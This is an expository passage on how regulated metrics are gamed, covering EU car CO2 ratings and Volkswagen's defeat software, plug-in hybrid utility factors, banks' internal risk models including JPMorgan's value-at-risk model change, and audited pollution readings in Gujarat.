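In 2020 the commission suspended the shareholder awards, and in 2021 it decided to replace the separate energy goals with a single metric, total system benefit, from 2024. This is the dollar value of the energy, generating capacity and greenhouse gas emissions that a programme avoids over the life of the equipment. Under those decisions, utilities have goals for total system benefit in 2025 and 2026, but their shareholders earn no bonus for meeting them. That removes the most direct reward for an inflated estimate. The goals remain, however, and the metric still depends on assumptions about hours of use, equipment life and free riders.

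## Carbon dioxide ratings of cars in the European Union

Anyone with a fuel receipt and an odometer can work out how much petrol a car burns and, since each litre releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, how much it emits. European law nevertheless relied on a laboratory test, and for years the official emissions of new cars fell much faster than their emissions on the road.

The European Union (EU) limits the average carbon dioxide rating, in grams per kilometre, of all the new cars a manufacturer sells in a year. Until 2024, firms that sold heavier cars had a somewhat higher limit. The EU announced the standard in 2007, passed it in 2009 and phased it in between 2012 and 2015. Since 2019, a manufacturer has owed €95 per gram above its limit for each car it sold. A firm that sells a million cars and exceeds its limit by two grams owes €190 million.

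Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, report that no carmaker met the standard when the EU announced it. Firms that left their fleets unchanged would have paid an average fine of €1,250 per car. National governments added their own incentives. France began to tax high-emission cars and subsidise cleaner ones in 2008, and Spain, Germany and the Netherlands tied car taxes to the rating between 2008 and 2010. A low rating therefore saved the buyer tax and helped the manufacturer avoid a fine. Before 2007, the same laboratory figure had appeared on labels and in advertisements for years, but no fine or tax depended on it. Researchers can therefore compare the figure's accuracy before and after fines and taxes were tied to it.

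### What the old test allowed

Until 2017 the rating came from the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on a kind of treadmill, while instruments captured the exhaust. In a separate test the car coasted down from speed, which showed how easily it moved through the air. Carmakers paid outside facilities to run the tests.

The European rules gave carmakers considerable freedom in preparing cars for the test and did not expressly forbid them to submit modified ones. American rules specify the test car and the procedure in much more detail. According to the press and industry accounts that Reynaert and Sallee summarise, firms removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over the seams between body panels, took off side mirrors and roof racks, and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the speeds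 and accelerations used in the test. The laboratory correctly recorded the emissions of the cars prepared in this way.

### The gap on the road

Reynaert and Sallee obtained records from a Dutch company that issues fuel cards, mostly to people with company cars. At each fill-up, the driver swiped the card and typed in the odometer reading. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. They measured the gap as the percentage by which a car's fuel consumption on the road exceeded its official rating. A car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres that uses 6 has a gap of 50 per cent.

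The average gap between official and on-road fuel consumption stayed between 12 and 20 per cent for cars released between 1998 and 2006, then widened to almost 55 per cent for cars released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, but on-road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the apparent gain in fuel economy since the new policies was false.

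A small part of the rise occurs because the gap is expressed as a percentage of a falling laboratory figure. If hills and air conditioning always added 0.8 litres to that figure, the gap would be 13 per cent on a rating of 6.2 litres and 20 per cent on a rating of 4 litres. But the gap also grew in litres.

People might also have started to drive differently. To separate this from gaming, Reynaert and Sallee compared cars of different ages in the same period. Drivers of a 2008 car and a 2009 car who fill up in 2010 face the same fuel prices, weather and traffic. They also adjusted for the model, the fuel type and each driver's annual distance. After these adjustments, the gap was still 41 percentage points wider for cars released in 2014 than for those released in 1998 or earlier. When they also adjusted for the car's age, assuming that the gap had been stable before 2006, the difference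 fell to 34 points.

Another possibility is that people drive less carefully when each kilometre costs them less. If so, the gap should have been larger and grown faster for diesel cars, which use about 30 per cent less fuel than petrol cars. But the gap for diesel cars was no larger and grew no faster.

The study has no proper comparison group, because every carmaker had to make similar improvements and knew about the standard years in advance. The main evidence for gaming is therefore the timing and the substantial widening of the gap between test and on-road performance at all ten brands with the most data. Some of the widening may have come from technology that saves more fuel in the test than on the road, which a carmaker could have fitted in good faith.

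### How misled buyers can gain

Reynaert and Sallee also studied who benefits from gaming by simulating the Dutch car market of 2007 under a rule that every carmaker must cut its average rating by 5 per cent. In the simulation, an honest firm complies by changing its prices until enough buyers switch to fuel-efficient cars, which raises the median price by €1,860. A firm that lowers its ratings by 5 per cent through gaming can sell the same cars as before without these price changes.

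Buyers who believe the false ratings sometimes choose the wrong car, or buy a car when they would be better off without one. In the simulation, these mistakes cost buyers €17 per household, but lower prices save them €232, a net gain of €215. Without the rule, the same gaming would cost buyers €24 per household, because carmakers could charge more for cars that seemed cheaper to run.

This calculation leaves out climate damage, which was the reason for the law. In the same simulation, gaming raised average emissions per car by 6.3 per cent compared with honest compliance and led more people to buy cars. Reynaert and Sallee do not claim that gaming is good for society. Even the gain to buyers depends on the assumption that the rule makes them worse off. If carmakers can save fuel for less than buyers would willingly pay, gaming instead leaves buyers €375 per household worse off.

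The simulation also suggests why the practice spread throughout the industry. A firm's profit rises by 38 per cent if it games while the others comply honestly, and falls by 16 per cent if it is the only honest firm. Without the regulation, the gain would be 20 per cent and the loss 10 per cent, so the regulation increased the pressure to game.

### Software that recognised the test

Tape and hard tyres made the test car unrepresentative, but the test still measured that car accurately. Volkswagen went further by fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the exhaust cleaning fully on for the test and cut it back on the road. This affected emissions of nitrogen oxides rather than carbon dioxide. Nitrogen oxides damage the lungs, and each car has to meet a limit for them.

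In 2013 engineers from West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the tests. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW with the same equipment, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty instruments could not explain the Volkswagens' high readings.

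The road tests did not prove intent, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. Regulators kept testing and withheld approval for the next year's models, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in an American court. This was falsification, because Volkswagen had told regulators that its cars complied when it knew they did not. Dutch fuel-card data could not have exposed it, because fuel consumption is a poor indicator of nitrogen oxide emissions.

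### A new test and a new starting point

In September 2017 the EU began to replace its old test with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, which it designed to be closer to real driving. By 2017, emissions on the road had come to exceed the ratings from the old test by around 40 per cent. The new test removed about half of this gap. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reported an excess of 21 per cent for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2024). It had expected some gap to remain because a laboratory can't reproduce every condition on the road.

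The figures come from fuel meters that nearly all new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars have had to carry since 2021. According to the European Commission, the law also requires national authorities to check official values by testing cars already in use.

The switch to a new test gave carmakers a temporary reason to report *higher* emissions, an example of the ratchet effect. The EU judged compliance by figures from the old test until the end of 2020, while later targets were to be percentage cuts from a starting point on the new one. A manufacturer could declare a higher value than it had measured. Suppose its cars measured 120 grams per kilometre and it declared 126. The required 15 per cent cut by 2025 would give a target of 107 grams from the declared figure, compared with 102 from the measured one.

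The Commission raised this concern in a July 2018 paper, which reported that declared values were on average several per cent above measured ones. In 2019 legislators decided to calculate the starting point from measured values, which removed the benefit of declaring a high figure but not the benefit of testing a car in a way that raised the measurement. Deliberate inflation to get easier targets remains a suspicion, because the gap could have another explanation. A firm that declares too low a value may fail later checks on its production cars, so an honest engineer would also leave a margin on an unfamiliar test.

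### The assumption behind plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a combustion engine and a battery that its owner can charge from the mains. The laboratory tests the car once with a charged battery and once with an empty one. It combines the two results using the utility factor, which is the share of distance the car is assumed to cover on electricity. This share is larger for cars with a longer electric range.

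If electric driving counts as zero emissions, a plug-in hybrid's rating is roughly its emissions when running on the engine, multiplied by one minus the electric share. The table shows the results for a plug-in hybrid that emits 170 grams per kilometre when running on its engine. The last column shows the average rating for a firm that sells 20 of these cars for every 80 petrol cars rated at 120 grams per kilometre.

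| Assumed electric share | Plug-in's rating | Firm's average |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 27 | 101 |
| 54% | 78 | 112 |
| 34% | 112 | 118 |
| 27% | 124 | 121 |

Reducing the assumed share from 84 to 27 per cent raises the firm's average by about 19 grams, although the cars and their drivers do not change. At €95 a gram, that could cost the firm more than €1,800 for every car it sells, including the petrol cars.

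The official factor is based on the assumptions that drivers start each day with a full battery and charge once a day, and that any extra charging during the day makes up for nights when they forget to plug in.

### What the fuel meters recorded

The European Commission's staff compared the official ratings of about 124,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 with readings of their emissions on the road. The cars emitted 139.4 grams per kilometre on average, 3.5 times their average rating of 39.6. Their ratings were 73 per cent lower than those of the petrol and diesel cars in the same data, but their emissions on the road were only 23 per cent lower. The plug-ins were about 470 kilograms heavier on average, so the comparison probably understates how much less they emit than an equally large petrol car.

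The staff calculated the real electric share in three ways:

- Cars covered 42 per cent of their distance in the mode that draws down the battery, whether or not the engine was running.
- They covered 31 per cent in that mode with the engine off.
- Electricity from the mains supplied 28 per cent of the energy that moved the cars.

The difference between the first two figures means that cars covered about a tenth of the distance with the engine running while the battery still had usable charge. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from the cars' design, for instance an electric motor too weak for fast driving, and not just from owners who neglect to charge. All three shares were lower when the staff gave more weight to cars that had travelled further. Fewer than 2 per cent of plug-ins emitted less than their rating.

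These readings covered only about 14 per cent of the plug-ins registered that year, and five manufacturers supplied most of the data. The manufacturers also collected the data themselves, so the measure was not strictly independent. But they had no reason to exaggerate the gap, which makes its size more credible. National authorities have had to collect readings at roadworthiness inspections since May 2023.

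Later data show a wider gap for plug-in hybrids. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, analysed European Environment Agency data on about 8 million cars for the organisation that had commissioned the Volkswagen road tests. They found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265 per cent more than their ratings, slightly above the Commission's figure of 252 per cent. Those registered in 2023 emitted 401 per cent more, or about five times their ratings. The gap for petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars rose only from 18 to 19 per cent.

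The gap could have risen to 401 per cent even if owners charged their cars as often as before. A plug-in that emits 139 grams on the road has a gap of about 250 per cent if its rating is 39.6, and about 400 per cent if its rating is 28. Since a longer electric range lowers the rating, carmakers could have widened the gap by fitting bigger batteries, even if drivers did not use the extra capacity.

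Some published comparisons confuse a percentage excess with a multiple. The preprint *Can Plug-in Hybrids Deliver the Promised CO2 Reductions?* (2026) found that 457,303 plug-in hybrids emitted an average of 138 grams on the road and 46 in the test. That is three times the rating, or an excess of 200 per cent, but the abstract calls it a gap of about 300 per cent. The Driven's *Real-world fuel consumption of plug-in hybrids is 300% higher than official ratings* (2026) reported on a German study of about a million plug-in hybrids. The excess in its title would mean four times the rating. Both studies found road emissions at least three times as high as the ratings.

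Díaz and colleagues estimate that the average carbon dioxide rating of new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while their emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent. Among cars with a combustion engine, including plug-in hybrids, ratings fell by 16 per cent and road emissions by only 1 per cent. Nearly all the real reduction came from people buying electric cars.

### The corrections and the case against them

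In 2023 the Commission decided to lower the assumed electric share in two steps, from 2025 and from 2027. After the first took effect, carmakers and their suppliers campaigned to stop the second, which was due to start for some cars in late November 2026. *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), an industry letter to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, affirmed support for the Paris climate agreement and argued that regulation should not favour one technology over another. InfluenceMap's *European Automotive Industry Seeks to Carve Out a Long-Term Role*, a collection of lobbying statements, quotes Matthias Zink, the president of the suppliers' association, who also wanted a freeze, as part of a "realistic regulatory framework" with a place for hybrids.

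The carmakers' appeal to neutrality is weak, because crediting plug-ins with electric driving that never happens already favours them over both petrol and fully electric cars. Their argument about the targets is better. The EU calculated the baseline for its later targets from cars registered in 2021, whose ratings used the old assumed share of electric driving. If it lowers that share and keeps the targets, the same fleet will be further from meeting them, although legislators never voted for stricter targets. California's utilities made a similar complaint about their goals, and here too the regulator could adjust the targets instead of keeping the old assumption.

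On 28 November 2026 the Commission proposed to postpone the second correction until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with a certified electric range of at least 80 kilometres. These cars would keep the 2025 factors, retroactively from 29 November. Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* reports that the Commission wanted to give manufacturers short-term flexibility and encourage longer ranges. The member states and the European Parliament can still object.

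The German carmakers' association welcomed the proposal but complained that a postponement to the end of 2029 was too short for firms to plan with, according to ecomento's *Neue Emissionsberechnung für Plug-in-Hybride soll erst 2030 kommen* (2026). The campaign group Transport & Environment wanted to keep the correction, partly because drivers pay more for fuel than the ratings suggest.

The proposal also creates a new threshold. Autotypos' *Για ποια plug-in υβριδικά θέλει η Κομισιόν να «παγώσει» τους κανόνες ρύπων;* points out that a car with a certified range of 80 kilometres would qualify but one with 79 would not. If carmakers respond to it, certified ranges should bunch at or just above 80. Some of these cars would have larger batteries, but others might only be better prepared for the range test.

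### Whether using the regulator's assumption is gaming

Regulators chose the electric share, and a carmaker that applied it reported the number the law required. A plug-in can therefore count as 27 grams without anyone falsifying data. Selling plug-ins for the sake of that figure is lawful, but it is still gaming because it improves the firm's average without a matching cut in emissions.

How far this describes the industry depends on why firms sold the cars. Governments subsidised plug-ins, many buyers wanted them, and some owners charge them every night. A firm that would have sold the same cars under an accurate factor gained from the regulator's mistake without gaming the ratings. Sales figures don't show which motive a firm had. If the second correction takes effect and carmakers quickly drop the models whose ratings rise most, that would suggest they had been selling them largely for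 the ratings.

The industry's campaign for a freeze is easier to classify as open lobbying for a more flattering metric, because by March 2024 the Commission had published evidence that the average plug-in hybrid drove far less on electricity than the test assumed.

The Commission's own conduct is mixed. It published data that discredited its own assumption, which it would hardly have done if it cared only about good figures. Yet it has now proposed to keep a factor for three more years, even though it concedes in its draft that the factor does not match real use.

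EU law also required the Commission to assess by 2026 whether it could adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 to stop the gap from growing. Carmakers would then have a reason to improve how their cars perform after the sale, for example by reminding owners to charge them. But an adjustment for growth alone would leave the existing gap in place, and the fuel meter readings would themselves become a regulated metric. Manufacturers still collect many of these readings, so the national inspections would matter more as an independent check.

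## Bank capital set by the banks' own risk models

Large banks may estimate the risk of their own loans, and the estimates help determine how much capital they must have. This differs from the case of plug-in hybrids, where regulators chose the favorable assumption that carmakers applied.

A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that comes from shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. Shareholders bear losses first. Suppose a bank lends 100 million, using 8 million of capital and 92 million of deposits. If borrowers fail to repay 5 million, the shareholders lose that amount and the depositors lose nothing. With only 4 million of capital, the same loss would wipe out the shareholders and leave depositors, their insurer or taxpayers to bear the remaining 1 million.

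Shareholders still have a reason to prefer less capital. If the loan earns 0.8 million a year after interest on deposits, they make 10 per cent on capital of 8 million but almost 20 per cent on 4 million. Deposit insurance strengthens this preference, because insured depositors have little reason to demand higher interest from a bank with less capital.

### From fixed weights to models

In 1988 a committee of bank supervisors that meets in Basel agreed on an international standard requiring banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of a bank's assets after each is multiplied by a risk weight. A loan of 100 million needed 8 million of capital at a weight of 100 per cent, and 4 million at 50 per cent.

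The first Basel agreement set a few fixed risk weights, and ordinary company loans had a weight of 100 per cent. A bank therefore needed as much capital to lend to a sound manufacturer as to a struggling one. Because the struggling one paid more interest, the rule gave banks a reason to prefer riskier borrowers.

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate a loan's risk weight from their own estimates. The main estimate is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to pay within the next year. Under the advanced version, a bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. Supervisors approve each model, and a formula set by regulators converts the estimates into the risk weight.

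Under the formula, the capital requirement rises steeply with default probability for safe borrowers and flattens for risky ones. For a typical unsecured loan of 100 million, a default probability of 0.38 per cent gives a risk weight of 65 per cent and a requirement of 5.2 million. At 0.54 per cent, the risk weight is 76 per cent and the requirement 6.1 million. A supervisor would struggle to tell these two probabilities apart, because 1,000 such loans would produce on average 3.8 defaults a year at the lower probability and 5.4 at the higher, and chance alone often produces a difference that large.

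### Two sets of predictions by the same banks

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records from 2008 to 2012 to test the banks' risk estimates. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the model-based approach. Those banks had to move their loans to it one portfolio at a time, usually within five years, as supervisors approved each model. They also reported default probabilities for loans they had not yet moved, but only the estimates for loans they had moved affected their capital.

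| Loans of the 45 banks | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an approved model | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Awaiting approval | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and slightly overestimated defaults where it didn't. The recession can't explain the difference, because it affected both groups and the gap persisted through the recovery.

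Because the two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of the banks at once, where one loan was under an approved model and the other was not. Both banks were predicting the same event, but for the same company in the same year, the reported probability was 22 to 29 per cent lower under an approved model. The order of approval does not seem to explain the result either, because supervisors first approved the models with the best data, which should have made those predictions more accurate.

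The pattern also fits the banks' incentives. Among loans already under approved models, banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same company in the same year. So did banks that depended more on lending for their income. But larger banks reported somewhat higher probabilities than smaller ones.

Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new approach, a change that supervisors could easily have spotted. The errors were concentrated in new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Loans in portfolios still awaiting approval showed no such change. A bank can't alter an approved model without permission, but its staff still judge matters such as the quality of a borrower's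 management, and they can leave bad news out.

To see the effect on capital, Behn and colleagues sorted the modelled loans into four equal groups by reported probability. The table gives the capital the formula requires per 100 of unsecured lending.

| Reported default probability | Capital, from the banks' estimates | Capital, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 3.9 | 7.8 |
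| 0.4% to 1.1% | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 13.5 | 14.3 |

In total, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, or 76 per cent more than the rules required for these loans. Sorting loans by the prediction exaggerates the error in the safest group, since a loan may be there only because a bank predicted too few defaults. But the same effect should make the predictions in the riskiest group too high, and even there actual defaults were about 1.2 times the predicted number.

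### Fifteen banks and the same borrowers

American data allow a more direct comparison because banks that share a large loan each report their own estimate of the borrower's default probability to regulators. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared fifteen banks' estimates for such loans between 2010 and 2013, measuring how far each estimate was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

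One bank's estimates of the probability of default were on average 25 per cent below the median, while another's were 69 per cent above it. If the median for a company was 1 per cent, the two banks would typically have reported 0.75 and 1.69 per cent. In an example from Plosser and Santos, lowering the probability from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent reduces the risk weight from 90 to 75 per cent, which saves 1.2 million of capital on a loan of 100 million.

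Banks with lower capital ratios tended to report lower default probabilities, with a difference of about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of capital ratio. The way the ratio is calculated would by itself produce the opposite pattern, because a lower estimate reduces risk-weighted assets and so raises the ratio.

Plosser and Santos tracked each bank's risk estimates over time and found that they fell relative to other banks' when the bank's own capital position weakened. The link was stronger for privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. A lasting difference in boldness, which might lead some banks to choose both thin capital and optimistic forecasts, explains neither result well. In the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), they kept the conclusion that banks with less capital report lower risk.

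The study's median reflects only other banks' estimates, so a bank far above it may have been too cautious and one far below it may have been right. Some of the fifteen banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital, though they had reason to settle on a favourable method before the trial ended.

The two studies also disagree on which loans give banks the most incentive to understate risk. Behn and colleagues expected the most underreporting among the safest borrowers, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital, and found it. Plosser and Santos reasoned that a risky loan needs a larger change to achieve the same saving, and found that the link with capital was strongest for the riskiest third. Both patterns may be real, but if opposite patterns can each count as a sign of incentives, finding one of them is not strong evidence on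 its own.

### The case for models, and the interest rates

The banks' models improved on fixed weights in one respect, which was that they ranked the four groups of German loans correctly by risk, though they got the level of capital wrong. Judged by actual defaults, the groups needed 6.1, 7.8, 9.4 and 14.3 of capital per 100. A fixed weight of 100 per cent requires 8 for all of them, which is too much for the safest and far too little for the riskiest.

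Banks' risk estimates can also differ for honest reasons. Banks have different records to learn from, and some are better at recovering money from borrowers who have stopped paying, though that skill affects the loss after a default, not the probability of one. Honest differences should also make some estimates higher and others lower, without following each bank's need for capital.

Competition could make honest estimates look biased. Suppose three banks estimate a company's default probability at 1, 2 and 3 per cent, and the true figure is 2 per cent. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and makes the loan, so the official records contain only the estimate of 1 per cent. Eliasson and Fosgerau described a similar selection effect in public works, and Behn and colleagues could not rule out this explanation for the banks' estimates.

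The interest rates suggest that this is not the full explanation. A bank that won business because it thought a borrower safe should have charged less. The German banks charged more on the loans they reported as safer, even among loans to the same company in the same year. This suggests that the loan officers who set the rates knew about risks that the capital calculation left out. In the American data, too, the risk estimates of banks with little capital explained less of the interest they charged, though only eight banks had made enough loans for this test.

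Interest rates are imperfect evidence of what a bank believes about a loan's risk, because they also depend on bargaining power. The German records don't contain the rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only about 4 per cent of their observations. The modelled loans defaulted more often than others in both the downturn and the recovery. This is evidence against another explanation for the rates, that lenders charge extra for loans that tend to default together in bad years, because such loans should default less often than others in good years.

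Under the advanced version, which gave banks more discretion, risk weights were lower and losses were higher. This is evidence against the defence that rigid rules caused the errors. Banks had to use approved models and attracted attention if they overrode them often, whereas they could change their prices at will. If that rigidity were the problem, banks with more discretion should have done better. The sample was too small for a full statistical test of the difference.

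Higher interest makes up for higher risk only if the bank keeps the money. The banks with approved models paid out 40 per cent of their profits to shareholders during these years.

Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging fraud. The evidence suggests that many banks used lawful discretion to lower their capital requirements, probably with some knowledge of the true risk. Supervisors were poorly placed to stop this because they examined hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates. Plosser and Santos add that there was no set penalty for a model that predicted badly, so a bank faced little of the risk that deterred forgery in the clinic's detection calculation.

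### JPMorgan's new risk model

The studies of loans infer motives from patterns, but US Senate investigators could read emails from JPMorgan Chase. Carl Levin, who chaired the investigating subcommittee, summarised its findings in a letter to regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

In late 2011 the bank's senior managers ordered its Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Ina Drew, who ran the office, wrote that the bank wanted regulators to accept a larger buyback of its shares. The obvious candidate for cuts was a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Closing about a third of the portfolio would have cut risk-weighted assets by $10 billion, freeing $800 million of capital at a capital requirement of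 8 per cent, but it might have cost slightly more than $500 million.

Drew asked whether there was a cheaper way. Her traders bought positions that were supposed to offset the existing ones and lower the calculated risk without a sale. The face value of the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion between January and March 2012. The trades failed to lower the calculated risk and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

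The office also had to keep its value-at-risk below a limit. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days in ordinary markets, here 1% or 5%. In January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed the figure over the limit. The subcommittee found that a new model, which the bank adopted at the end of that month, cut the figure by about half, although the traders had sold nothing.

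Approval for the changes went up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* (2013). An official from the bank's main regulator agreed at a Senate hearing that the new measurements should have been a warning sign. The bank went back to the old model after the losses. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), a hostile blog post, dismissed the suggestion that the new model merely had a serious bug.

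The timing is suspicious, although a manager who sincerely thought the old model too strict would also have been most eager to replace it when it got in the way. The office's treatment of another model makes this innocent explanation harder to accept. The bank's research staff used that model to calculate the loss that the office had only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding in a year. The figure more than quadrupled in under seven weeks, reaching $6.3 billion by the end of February, and a senior risk manager in the office called it "garbage". The office had therefore rejected a model whose result was unwelcome within about five weeks of adopting one whose result it liked.

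The eventual loss was close to the model's $6.3 billion figure, which Levin cited as proof that models can be accurate. The match is weaker evidence than he suggested, because a loss of that size should have had about a one in a hundred chance, and it came in fairly calm markets. The model may therefore have understated the danger too. Its figure was still a useful warning, since the traders made some of their largest purchases afterwards, in the second half of March.

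The bank set its own value-at-risk limit, just as AI developers write their own safety thresholds. Value-at-risk is also an input to the capital requirement for traded assets, but banks could use one model for the regulator and another for their own limits. Levin asked regulators to reconsider this practice and to push banks towards standardised models.

### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a compromise called the output floor. Banks may keep many of their models, but their total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. If the loan of 100 million has a standard weight of 100 per cent and a modelled weight of 50 per cent, the bank needs 8 million of capital under the standard weight and 4 million under its model. If this were its only loan, the floor would raise the requirement from 4 million to 72.5 per cent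 of 8 million, or 5.8 million.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain from low estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. If a bank had equal amounts of unsecured lending in each of the four German groups, its own estimates would give an average requirement of 6.5 per 100. That is above the floor of 5.8, so the bank would not have to add any capital, even though actual defaults imply a requirement of 9.4.

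The floor also affects honest banks. A bank whose loans are safe enough for a weight of 50 per cent has to hold the same 5.8 million as one that has underestimated its risk. Once a bank is at the floor, replacing a loan to a safe company with a loan to a risky one may not require any extra capital, which was the weakness of the fixed weights in 1988.

*Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a review of the research, favours simpler frameworks such as a leverage ratio, which sets required capital as a percentage of total assets without weighting them by risk. A bank can't lower this requirement with an optimistic default estimate, but the requirement is the same for safe and risky loans, so it works better alongside risk weights than in place of them.

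The European Union began to apply the output floor in January 2025, at 50 per cent. The floor is 55 per cent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. At 55 per cent, the loan in the example would need 4.4 million in capital. But the EU has granted a concession until the end of 2032 for companies without a credit rating, which include almost all the German borrowers that Behn and colleagues studied. When a bank calculates the floor, it may give such a company a standard weight of 65 per cent instead of 100 if it estimates the default probability at no more than 0.5 per cent. The concession therefore depends on the bank's own estimate, which the floor is supposed to keep in check. With the lower weight, even the full floor would be only 72.5 per cent of 5.2 million, or about 3.8 million, so the requirement would remain the modelled 4 million.

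Britain has postponed its version until January 2027, when the floor is due to start at 60 per cent.

The United States already has a stricter rule. Under a 2010 law, a large bank must meet the standard requirement even if its models give a lower one, so the loan in the example needs the full 8 million. In 2023 American regulators proposed to stop using banks' own models for credit risk and to apply the 72.5 per cent floor to the remaining models, mainly those for trading. The banks fought the plan, and at the start of 2026 the regulators were still preparing a replacement.

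## Pollution readings in India and China

An inspector can measure the smoke from a factory chimney again within days, while bank supervisors learn that a default estimate was too low only when borrowers fail to pay. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers had inspectors take these repeat measurements, and they also changed how auditors were hired and paid at a randomly chosen half of the factories. They could therefore test what caused false readings, whereas the studies of cars and banks had to infer causes from timing and patterns.

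### Auditors whom the factories chose and paid

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. Most factories in the scheme hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditors measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The scheme's written rules were strict. The board could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a factory that submitted no report risked losing its water and electricity.

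Few people trusted the audit reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School case study (2016), factory owners sued in 2005 to end the scheme, complaining that the board never did anything with the audits. A board official suspected some auditors of withholding recommendations but had no proof.

Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a textile mill would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors had evidently not taken them all.

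### The experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They studied the 473 small and medium-sized factories that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile mills. A lottery put 233 factories into a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

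The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, at the same places and by the same methods. These "backchecks" typically took place about ten days after the audit.
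- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked factories under the old system. Those factories' auditors did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at 408 factories from both groups.

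### What the backchecks found

The table compares the auditors' readings with the backchecks. The first row covers dust from boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The second covers all the air and water pollutants, and its figures are approximate.

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: backchecks | New system: auditors | New system: backchecks |
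|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust at 75 to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| Any pollutant within its limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Honest auditing could also have produced the bunching of dust readings just under the limit, if mills had spent just enough on filters to comply or officials had set the limit at a level most mills could narrowly meet. In either case the backchecks would have bunched there too, but 59 per cent of them were above the limit.

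The backchecks also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor protecting a dirty client has no reason to overstate the emissions of a clean one, so some auditors probably wrote down a plausible figure because that was cheaper than measuring.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this to about 5 per cent, but auditors still reported far too many dust readings as just under the limit.

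Factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when a backcheck would take place, so part of the gap between the two readings may come from mills that ran their filters for the auditor and turned them off afterwards. Even an honest auditor would then have reported less pollution than the backcheck found. But this can explain only a small part of the gap, unless factories under the new system prepared less for the visits. Those factories also knew the audit dates, and their audit and backcheck readings agreed much better.

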